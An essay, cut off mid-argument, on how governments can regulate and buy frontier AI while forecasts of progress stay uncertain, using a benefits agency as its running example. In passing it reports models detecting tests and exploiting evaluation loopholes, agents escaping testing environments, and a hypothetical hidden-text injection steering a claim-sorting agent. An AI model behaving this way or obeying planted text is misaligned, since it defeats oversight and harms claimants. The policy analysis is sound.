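# Whether public institutions can govern frontier AI responsibly while forecasts of progress remain uncertain

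## What governments must decide and what they do not know

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer, whereas a narrow system does one job, like playing chess. A system at the frontier this year will probably be ordinary in two years. Few companies develop frontier systems, partly because of the cost. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

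Public institutions (ministries, regulators, courts, audit bodies, agencies and state testing institutes) make rules for the companies that develop frontier AI, and they also buy AI and use it in their own work. Around 70% of countries report using AI to improve internal government processes, and a third use it to help design and implement policy, according to IVADO's *Governing with AI* (2026), which announces a policy brief by the Canadian research consortium and the University of Ottawa. Those figures cover AI of every kind, so the share of countries using frontier systems could be much lower. The two roles can also conflict, because a government may need to restrain the same firms from which it wants to buy capable systems cheaply and soon.

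### Two decisions that depend on the AI of 2029

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether developers must test each new model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If the models of 2029 are about as capable as today's, a modest rule may be enough, because testers have already encountered the main dangers and companies have had time to build safeguards. If they are far more capable, the regulator will want the law, laboratories and trained staff in place before those models arrive.

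Regulators cannot wait until they know how AI will progress. Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best systems improve markedly from month to month. A testing law that governments start drafting now will therefore apply mostly to models that do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test designed around today's models could pass a dangerous successor.

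Suppose a benefits agency is considering a five-year contract for an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little or no human oversight. The agent would read claims, ask for missing documents and draft decisions. If progress stalls, it will keep making the mistakes it makes now, staff will have to check every file, and much of the promised saving will disappear. If progress continues, the product may look poor by the third year next to cheaper rivals, or the supplier may upgrade it until it can handle a whole claim alone. In that case the agency must still answer for every refusal, because public responsibility cannot pass to a vendor, as Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. But by then it may have let go the caseworkers who knew how to check a decision. Not buying also carries a risk, because claimants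 in the backlog will keep waiting.

Both bodies are committing themselves for several years, so they need at least a rough idea of what AI will be able to do in that time.

### What frontier AI can do in December 2026

Capability has risen fast enough to upset plans made two years ago. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. On software tasks it went from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, by the measurements of the research organisation METR that appear in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The strongest systems now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams of agents. In mathematics they have gone from gold-medal scores on olympiad problems in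 2025 to proving theorems that had been open for decades. The time horizon has limits as a guide to anything else. It covers one kind of work, and a 50% success rate would be useless in a benefits office, so the Government Office for Science warns against reading it as a measure of autonomy in general. Control is imperfect too. Agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google have escaped their testing environments in recent incidents, which Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) take as their starting point in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*

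### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

People who advise governments on AI often blur the different terms for statements about the future. Climate science has had to be stricter. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, which reprints wording from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, usually with probabilities. A projection gives the climate's simulated response if emissions follow an assumed path, without claiming that they will.

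Both forecasts and projections exist for AI. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, which anyone will be able to check in 2031. A projection extends a trend line. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that time horizons on software tasks had been doubling every seven months. Applying that rate to the 4-minute horizon of March 2024 gives roughly 40 minutes for February 2026. METR measured 12 hours, which implies a doubling about every three months. That rate is crude because it uses only two endpoints, and a different starting month would give a different one. The arithmetic behind the 40-minute projection was correct, but the result depended on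 the doubling time staying at seven months and would have misled only planners who ignored that condition.

The conditions attached to a projection are easy to drop. According to the World Bank's climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once somebody labels it "most likely".

A scenario describes a plausible future, without giving it a probability, so that plans can be tested against it. The OECD has published four such scenarios for AI in 2030 and the British government five. A ministry uses them by working out how a draft policy would fare in each. The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its scenarios so that departments could add their own. Unlike a forecast, a scenario can be useful without coming true. The most common misuse is to order the scenarios from slow to fast progress and plan for the middle one, which treats it as a forecast although nobody has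 done the work to support it as one.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The reason for leaving out the probabilities is a distinction between two kinds of not knowing. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A fire insurer, for example, deals with risk. It cannot predict which house will burn, but it can use records of many houses to set a premium.

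Deep uncertainty is the condition in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on the list of outcomes. Much of what governments want to know about frontier AI is uncertain in this way. In an example from Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, experts may know that AI systems can help with certain hacking tasks but have no estimate of how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become across an economy. There are few comparable past cases, the systems keep changing, and they do not always behave in use as they do in controlled tests. Anyone can still assign a probability, but it will not be based on the kind of records insurers use.

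The Government Office for Science goes further and says that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data. That seems too strong as a general claim about AI. Evidence will answer some of the open questions, such as whether a given safeguard stops a given misuse, or how many errors an agent makes on real benefit claims. Other questions probably will not be answered in time, above all how capable systems will be in 2030, which no one can know for certain before then. The case for waiting depends heavily on how many questions fall into each group.

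Governments should not ignore an outcome just because its probability is poorly known. The IPCC's *Annex VII Glossary* has an entry for events whose probability is low or not well known but whose effects could be very large, and it treats them as something decision-makers should consider even though they are not the most likely result.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

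Evidence arrives slowly, for reasons that more research money would only partly fix. Tests before release predict real-world behaviour poorly. Developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, problems in training and internal test results. Effects on jobs or on people's judgement take years to show. The institutions that would use the evidence are also slow. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, quotes participants who call this the pacing problem. One of them, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complained that an international standard on managing AI risk had taken four to five years to write.

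Acting early has already caused a small problem. Some current rules cover models based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's performance by using more computing power each time it runs, and a threshold based on training alone may miss that improvement. The people who chose the threshold had good reasons, since it was the best indicator they had at the time.

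The danger of waiting is harder to illustrate, since the worst cases have not happened. The closest example is from 2025, when several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had no proof that the models would do so, and conclusive proof of that kind of harm might come only from an attack.

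Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they describe both mistakes without saying which is worse. Which is worse depends on how much harm each would do and how easily a government could undo it, and the answer may differ between a testing rule and a benefits contract.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The problem is older than AI. In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, called it the dilemma of control. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know what those effects will be while they can still change the technology. But "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as Collingridge put it in a line that appears in Edge's *What is your favorite deep, elegant, or beautiful explanation?* (2012). By the time people know the effects, control has become "costly and slow", in the words quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma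 of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

A technology becomes harder to control as it ages because people adapt their habits and institutions to it, and groups form with an interest in keeping it as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts this process at the centre of the dilemma. Five years into its contract, the benefits agency would be one of those groups. It would have rebuilt its procedures around the agent, so it would have strong reasons to oppose a rule that took the agent away.

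The two dilemmas overlap. Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to change while people were still learning about it. The evidence dilemma adds that rules can also become hard to change, so a regulator's early mistake may be as difficult to reverse as a late start. With frontier AI, ignorance and entrenchment have arrived together, rather than one after the other as Collingridge pictured. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé cite figures showing that the share of firms using AI across the OECD rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Meanwhile, each new generation of models makes part of the evidence about the last one out of date.

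Much of Collingridge's argument concerns remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma and seldom engage with the rest. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices whose errors they can find and correct (he called this corrigibility), and to manage entrenchment before it sets in. For the agency, that might mean a shorter contract, a second supplier and a core of caseworkers who still decide claims by hand. Each of these costs money, which will look wasted if the agent works well.

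### Four positions and five questions

There are four competing positions on what governments should do. The first is that they should act on present evidence rather than rely on any single forecast, watch the results and revise their rules on a set cycle, as in Xavier's adaptive framework. The second is that they should wait for better evidence before making binding rules. The third is that they should prioritize adopting AI rapidly in government, because delay also has drawbacks and institutions learn about AI by using it. The fourth is that they should act now on the forecast of rapid progress, because preparations would come too late if they began only after the forecast was confirmed.

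Xavier describes two of the rival positions as waiting passively for certainty and accelerating uncritically under procurement or political pressure. Few of their defenders would accept those descriptions, and both positions have better versions.

Five questions divide the four:

1. How uncertain is AI progress through 2030? The wider the plausible range, the weaker the case for acting on one forecast.
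2. Does any policy do acceptably well in every scenario, or does each one fail badly somewhere?
3. Can triggers work in time? A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that brings a stricter or looser rule into force, and it is useless if the event comes after the harm.
4. Do governments have the staff, the access to information and the legal power to carry out what they decide?
5. What has government use of AI delivered so far, in money, in time and in the quality of decisions?

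## The case for not relying on one forecast

Fabio Correa Xavier makes the fullest case that public institutions should not base their rules on any single forecast of AI progress. Xavier's framework is for ministries, courts, regulators, oversight bodies and large agencies, and mostly concerns AI that those bodies use themselves. The argument has three stated premises and depends on a fourth that Xavier mostly leaves unstated.

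### The argument, premise by premise

AI capability is growing quickly but unevenly. Leading systems do well in hard subjects and still fail at some tasks that look easier, such as certain kinds of counting, spatial reasoning and recovering from errors in long jobs. Xavier took those examples from evidence available in early 2026, and some are probably out of date, but the argument depends only on the general point that a high score on one kind of work does not guarantee reliability on another. A model that solves research-level mathematics may still put a bereavement claim in the wrong queue, and a benefits agency would not learn that from a mathematics benchmark.

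The second premise is that evidence of harm lags behind the harm itself. Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and some cyberattacks, and people use it to make intimate images of others without their consent, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Xavier concludes that officials should not dismiss a harm because the data are incomplete, or claim more precision than the data support. Xavier wants immediate safeguards against well-documented harms and monitoring of emerging ones, with thresholds that trigger controls.

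Third, nobody can rule out any of the main paths to 2030. Xavier bases this on the OECD's four scenarios, which range from a plateau to acceleration, and reduces them to three conditions in which progress slows, continues at roughly its current rate, or accelerates substantially. The advances of 2026 have since ruled out a plateau that began early in the year, but not a slowdown in 2027 or 2028.

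Xavier's conclusion that rules must stay usable under all three conditions needs a further premise, that a wrong guess would have serious consequences and take years to undo. Without it, an official who thought rapid progress 90% likely could accept every premise so far and still plan mainly for rapid progress, changing course later if necessary. The premise seems to hold for both the testing law and the five-year benefits contract. The argument is much weaker for decisions with lower stakes that are easier to reverse, such as a three-month trial of a transcription tool, where a single best guess will usually do.

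The conclusion also assumes that some set of rules can work acceptably well in all three cases, which needs to be checked with stress tests rather than argued.

### Between waiting and rushing

Xavier also proposes planning for several rates of progress as an alternative to passive waiting and hurried buying, because both habits depend on a forecast that few people state. An agency that waits for certainty assumes that little will go wrong in the meantime, which is most plausible if progress slows. An agency that buys because a supplier has made an offer, or a minister has made an announcement, assumes that the product will improve fast enough to make up for weak checks.

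According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a few American states have introduced procedures for deciding about certain AI systems, but too many leaders accept claims of public benefit at face value. They plan how to introduce a system without first deciding whether to use it.

When nobody is clearly responsible for AI, Xavier expects the same institution to swing between using it too little and experimenting without controls. The remedy is to make senior officials decide in advance how much risk they will accept, what would make them tighten the controls, and who will pay for the monitoring. Cautious agencies then have permission to start using AI, and hasty ones have a reason to stop.

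### The six layers in a benefits agency

Xavier describes the framework's six layers in general terms. The example below follows one purchase through all of them, using invented numbers. Suppose the benefits agency begins with a narrower job than the one in the previous section. The AI agent reads each new claim and sorts it into one of three queues: pay quickly, ask for more documents, or refer to an investigator. A caseworker still makes every decision.

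The agency first needs someone to track what AI systems can do, which Xavier calls capability intelligence. This includes how long they can work alone, which tools they can operate, how much they gain from extra time to reason, and how reliable they are in the agency's own field. For sorting claims, reliability in the field matters most. To measure it, the agency could set aside 500 old claims that experienced caseworkers have sorted and the supplier has never seen, and test every new version of the agent on them. It should also watch for new abilities, because if a version can write a convincing refusal letter, managers will be tempted to use it for that.

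Xavier would next have the agency assign each use a risk tier based on the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether anyone can reverse an error. The risk could be misuse, such as a claimant hiding text in an uploaded document that instructs the agent to choose the fast queue. It could be a malfunction, such as the agent sending an urgent claim to the slow queue. There is also a systemic risk that, over several years, the agency might lose the ability to sort claims without its supplier. Xavier lists benefits administration as a critical sector. Reversibility differs between queues. The agency can recover some of the money it pays out too quickly, but a family that loses its home during a mistaken investigation will not get it back when the agency corrects the mistake.

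Conditional controls are "if-then" rules that the agency sets in advance. When a stated event occurs, access narrows, human oversight increases, an independent review begins or the system stops. Suppose caseworkers re-sort 200 randomly chosen claims by hand each month. If they find five or more serious errors by the agent, staff take over all sorting until someone has found the cause. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is 1%, chance alone will trigger this rule about one month in twenty. If the true rate has risen to 4%, the rule will catch it about nine months in ten. A lower limit would catch more real problems but cause more false alarms. The agency should choose the limit before it signs the contract, because afterwards its managers will have a stake in defending the system.

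Xavier's fourth layer, defence in depth, means not relying on any single safeguard. The agency would combine limits built into the model, restricted access to other systems, logs, incident reports, monitoring after launch and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. For example, if the agent mis-sorts 300 of 10,000 claims and a first check misses a fifth of the errors, 60 remain. A second check that also misses a fifth leaves 12, but only if the two checks fail independently. A second copy of the same model will probably miss many of the same claims, so the number remaining could be much closer to 60.

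The agency must also redesign its organisation. Xavier asks for a written plan covering changes to the work, training, records, responsibility for data, who can override the agent and how a claimant can get a review. This layer has the most research behind it, with studies of digital government repeatedly linking the benefits of AI to changes in routines and structure. If managers cut the sorting team on the day the agent arrives, the remaining staff won't have time to use their right to override it. *Governing with AI*, a policy brief from IVADO and the University of Ottawa, recommends redesigning the service around a real problem before deploying anything. If half the backlog comes from a form that claimants misread, a better form may reduce it more than an agent would.

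The last step is a review every three or six months, which must cover incidents, near misses, model updates, dependence on suppliers and any change in how much the agent does alone.

The rate of progress changes each layer:

| Layer | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability intelligence | Rerun the 500 test claims when the supplier changes the agent | Rerun them at every release and try rival products | Write new tests often, since a model may recognise or outgrow the old ones |
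| Risk tiering | Keep the agent classed as a sorting tool | Reclassify it when it begins to request documents or draft decisions | Class it as a decision-maker as soon as caseworkers start approving whatever it suggests |
| Conditional controls | Rely mainly on the monthly error limit | Add a limit for each new task | Suspend the agent after any action outside its permitted list |
| Defence in depth | Budget for human checks as a permanent cost | Move human checks to the queues with most errors | Rely more on hard limits, such as no access to payments, because people cannot check the volume |
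| Organisational redesign | Keep most caseworkers and expect a modest saving | Retrain some as checkers and appeal officers | Keep a core who can still sort by hand |
| Review cycle | Every six months | Every three months | Every three months, and before each major upgrade |

Much of this work is the same in every column. The agency needs the test claims, the monthly sample, the logs and a route for appeals in every case, so it can pay for them now without settling on a forecast for 2030. The columns differ most on staffing. The agency would need nearly all its caseworkers if progress slowed, but might need only a few dozen if it accelerated, and the framework has no formula for how many to keep in the meantime. The agency would have to either pay for staff it may not need or risk having too few.

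### Planning from forecasts without choosing one

Of three other versions of this view, the one from RAND, an American research organisation, gives forecasts the largest role. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define primarily as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They found the forecasting methods immature but still informative about the direction of progress. They advise using forecasts to decide which scenarios to plan for, and advise against optimising plans for any one date.

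This approach comes from defence planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they disagree about how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially ones nobody has prepared for. A ministry can therefore plan for AGI by 2030 even if that is not its best estimate.

Sarma and colleagues give another reason why officials make little use of forecasts. A minister who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given decision would raise or lower that chance. They would prefer forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a capability would develop under different levels of investment or after a diplomatic agreement.

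Policies differ in how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it is distant. Governments should say openly which assumption such a policy rests on and reconsider it as evidence comes in.

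The right moment to act also varies by field. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments act on security when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern even before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue steadily whatever the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait until there are observed effects on the labour market, but governments must build the systems for paying and retraining people years earlier.

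In the RAND version, however, Sarma and colleagues want security policies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Their reason is the potential harm rather than the likelihood of short timelines, since a dangerous capability that catches a government unprepared would do far more damage than building testing facilities too early. They also recognize that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, while the harms of excessive caution stay hard to see. Nobody can count the research projects that people never began, or the small firms that compliance costs kept out of a market.

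Xavier wants triggers to bring controls into force automatically. Sarma and colleagues at RAND want a trigger to start a reassessment, because people may dispute what a capability threshold means when a system crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. One of their examples is an AI system that completes a software project of several weeks by itself. Two working weeks are about 80 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach 80 hours around October 2026 if it doubled every three months, or around September 2027 if it doubled every seven months. An official using this trigger would need to keep measuring the time horizon but would not need to predict which doubling time is correct.

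The right answer to this disagreement is probably different for each of the two decisions in the previous section. An automatic stop suits the benefits agency, which can go back to sorting by hand within days and restart the agent a week later. A national rule that automatically halted the release of new models would do much more harm if triggered by mistake, so RAND's caution is more persuasive there.

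### Building the power to regulate before using it

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, addresses regulators rather than agencies that use AI. It argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while rapidly building the means to regulate well later.

The case rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is that its capabilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain. The third is that a technology this important, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions for that oversight will take years to build. The argument against waiting depends mostly on the fourth assumption,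 because a government that could hire experts and set up secure laboratories in a month would have little reason to start early.

The essay proposes many measures. Companies would report the results of their safety tests to a government office and publish the less sensitive information. Employees who warn the government of a serious danger would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would test models, help companies protect them from theft and recruit more experts than today's rules require. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve of private-sector specialists whom the American government could call on in an emergency.

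Winter and Bullock think most of this would place very little burden on developers. The United States came close to trying part of it under President Biden, with a proposed rule that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimated that compliance would mean about five companies each sending an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, which shows how easily a change of government can remove such an option.

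The plan also includes flexible definitions. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator write and update the definition. They accept that this gives unelected officials more power, and would limit the delegation and strengthen legislative oversight.

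The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on such preparation, provided that it does not hold back innovation. They argue that, given what is at stake, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth funding. With a 5% chance of success, a measure pays for itself if its benefit when it works is more than 20 times its cost. That seems easy to believe of a whistleblower law, but as a general rule it is too permissive, because the benefit is a guess and almost any proposal can qualify if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. Sarma and colleagues warn about this overreach. A finance ministry would still have to compare these measures with one another and with everything else it could fund.

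The view also relies on forecasting, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge. They predict that transformative AI may arrive and that it would have military uses. They do not predict when it will arrive or what form it will take, so they commit to much less than they would by giving a date. If progress stalls for good, they expect most of their measures to prove redundant.

Libertarian critics worry that a government given these powers will look for reasons to use them. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise the powers will never be abused. The best reply is that most of them let a government gather information but not forbid anything. Winter and Bullock also left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could turn them against its opponents. The reply works well for reporting and testing but less well for flexible definitions, since a regulator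 that can update the meaning of "frontier model" can also widen it.

### Reducing vulnerability instead of estimating probability

The newest version of this case comes from *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers developed with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. As Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé explain in their article of 4 December 2026, the guide shifts policymakers' attention from predicting the likelihood of harm to making society less vulnerable, stopping harms from spreading and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

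The benefits agency can do all of this without a forecast. As Collingridge's advice suggested, it can make itself less vulnerable by keeping caseworkers who can still do the job by hand, and it can sign a short contract so that it can change course. It can also introduce the AI agent one district at a time, so that an error harms hundreds of people instead of hundreds of thousands.

Deciding whether these precautions are worth their cost still requires a rough judgment of probability. Suppose the manual backup costs $100,000 a year and would prevent $5 million of damage if the agent failed badly. The backup pays for itself if the chance of such a failure is above 2% a year ($100,000 divided by $5 million). Officials only need to judge whether the probability is likely to be above 2%, which is often much easier than estimating it. The backup would also help after a flood, a cyberattack or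 the supplier's bankruptcy, so it could be worth buying even if the chance of the agent failing badly were somewhat lower.

Resilience is a weaker approach where a single failure could do enormous harm. Better hospitals and faster vaccines would reduce the damage from an engineered pathogen, but most people would still want to stop a model from helping to create one. Resilience also tends to put the cost on the public, while the company that created the danger carries on as before. The Mila guide therefore fits the agency's problem better than the regulator's, and a government that adopted it would probably still want the reporting and testing powers that Winter and Bullock propose.

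### Objections and replies

Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework as a whole and describes the paper as a synthesis of institutional reports and selected research, with no original trial. The paper relies heavily on the International AI Safety Report and the OECD's scenarios. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé also use the safety report. Agreement among these authors is weaker support than it looks because some of them draw on the same evidence.

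A defender can reply that the rival positions have not passed such a trial either, and that an agency can test some parts of the framework cheaply. The benefits agency could randomly assign half of its new claims to the agent and half to hand sorting for three months, then compare delays, errors and successful appeals. This would show whether the agent and the checks around it work today. Because the trial would cover only one rate of progress, it could not test the framework's main claimed advantage, that it stays usable when progress speeds up.

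A more practical worry is that the framework is hardest for the least capable institutions to carry out. It expects an agency to follow AI research, design error limits, rewrite its procedures and hold serious reviews several times a year. The IVADO brief states that in bodies without this capacity, AI is more likely to entrench bureaucratic dysfunction, bias and opacity than to improve performance or fairness. A small agency might fill in six templates without changing how it works.

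Agencies can share some of the work. One central team can monitor capabilities for every agency, and the IVADO brief recommends collective procurement, which would give small buyers more power over vendors. Risk tiering also means a tool for summarising meetings needs far less attention than one that sorts claims. An agency that finds it cannot manage the six layers knows it should not buy the agent yet. Weak agencies would need skilled staff under the rival positions too. One that waits still needs someone who can recognise good evidence when it appears, and one that adopts quickly needs people who can spot a failing system, but none of this helps claimants whose agency is not ready.

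Officials can also use the term "adaptive" to justify delay, since they can always call for another review and the term sets no limit on how long reviews may continue. According to IVADO, Catherine Régis, who co-wrote the brief, sees a slow and steady approach to government AI adoption, with ambition from the start, as a sign of seriousness rather than indecision. But outside observers may be unable to tell the two apart for years.

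A better reply is that an adaptive policy should contain promises that outsiders can check. Xavier's version does this best, because it has a fixed review date and controls that start automatically. If the benefits agency finds six serious errors in its monthly sample and the agent is still sorting claims the next day, anyone with the figures can see that the agency broke its own rule. RAND's version is weaker on this point, since a reassessment can end with a decision to do nothing. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed many remarkable milestones, but no single one has changed policy dramatically. Winter and Bullock want governments to act when the need for regulation becomes clear, but they do not settle who decides that it has. A reader made the same point in a comment on Bullock's article, calling the decision to use the option the harder problem.

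The adaptive approach is weakest when AI progresses quickly. Some leaders of frontier AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, accept that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if AGI arrives that soon. They argue that governments should therefore start immediately on whatever they can do quickly. An institution that reviews its rules every six months would hold two to eight reviews in that time, and a new law might not be ready even by the last one.

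## The case for waiting for better evidence

Some people who distrust forecasts of AI want no new restrictions until there is good evidence about which harms frontier AI causes and which measures reduce them. They reason that nobody can say what the rules will have to deal with, and that a rule costs money from the day it takes effect, while its benefits depend on a guess about the technology.

Several American politicians and investors argued this way in 2024, most of them during or soon after the fight over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects their statements to criticise them. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen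 Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing law until they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Lofgren's statement is weaker now than in 2024 because tests in 2025 could not rule out that AI could help with biological weapons. But the general case for waiting doesn't depend on that statement.

### What early rules can get wrong

Early rules can be hard to undo. A company that has hired auditors and rebuilt its testing to satisfy a rule can't get the money back if legislators later decide the rule was unnecessary. It may even want to keep the rule, since newer rivals will have to bear the same expense. The difficulty of repeal varies a lot, though. The European Union postponed a large part of its AI law in 2026, before that part had taken effect.

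An early rule may also regulate the wrong thing. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives several examples. A law might class all AI in benefits offices as high-risk, but an office may use one system to decide claims and another to turn scanned letters into text. Those two systems could differ more in risk than a benefits office and an insurer do.

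Some laws divide decisions into those that are fully automated and those that are not. Suppose an agency lets an AI agent approve claims alone, while caseworkers check every refusal and a random sample of approvals. A law with only two categories may treat this agency like one that checks nothing, which would give the agency less reason to pay for the checks. Rules can also put a duty on the wrong company. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every use that other firms will make of it, so it cannot comply with a law that holds it responsible for all of them.

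Compliance costs tend to favour large companies. If meeting a rule costs $2 million a year, a firm with revenue of $1 billion spends 0.2% of its revenue, while a firm with revenue of $10 million spends 20%. Requiring licences to build powerful AI would go further by limiting the number of suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor think having few suppliers would itself be dangerous, because a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Legislators can reduce the disadvantage to smaller firms by giving them lighter duties, but a small firm can also build a harmful system.

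Finally, existing law already covers much of the harm. Fraud is a crime whether or not it involves a chatbot, and the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices that contain AI. Governments can fill gaps after they appear, as they did with new trading curbs after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. This approach works only for harms that a society can recover from the first time they happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that it is often uncertain how liability law applies to AI, and they point out that the 2016 US rules for small drones increased drone use by clarifying what was legal.

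Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy, writing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The belief that AI may soon escape human control is controversial in this sense, so a licensing law that rests on it could not be justified to people who don't share it. But the belief that AI will stay controllable is controversial too, and people who would be harmed if it proved wrong could reasonably reject a policy that relies on it.

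### AI as normal technology

Waiting does little damage only if harm develops slowly enough for governments to notice it and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-developed reasons for thinking it will in "AI as Normal Technology." They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through the same gradual process, over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies.

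They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products and from spreading those products through the economy. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Surveys can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

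Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that the health software company Epic sold hospitals. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, but in this case the caution came after they had started using the tool.

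The essay dates from April 2025, and its remarks about unreliable agents are already dated because agents have improved so much since. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this objection, and say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the limits come from how organisations change. That is a fair defence of their economic forecast.

Slow adoption is a much weaker defence against misuse. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it can rely on a new system, but a criminal group can use a capable model the week it gets access. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should defend the points where an attack would land, for example by controlling dangerous biological materials and helping software makers find and fix flaws first. In 2025 they believed that automated searches for software flaws favoured defenders. They made their cybersecurity advice conditional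 on that remaining true, so somebody has to keep checking whether it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend active policy. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right, by funding research on how criminals actually use AI, requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be more transparent, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. They also recommend resilience, as the Mila guide does, and in the later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they regret not making clear that it matters for diffuse risks as well as for catastrophes. Much of this resembles the preparation that Winter and Bullock call radical optionality. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical mainly of restrictions, such as licences and bans on models that anyone can download.

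### The arithmetic of delay

A simple model shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs C, and p is the probability that it is needed. A government that acts now pays C whatever the truth turns out to be. A government that waits a year learns whether the rule is needed. If it isn't, the government pays nothing. If it is, the government pays C after all, and society also suffers a loss L from the harm done in the meantime. The expected cost of waiting is p(C + L), so waiting is cheaper when

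p(C + L) < C, or L < C(1 − p)/p.

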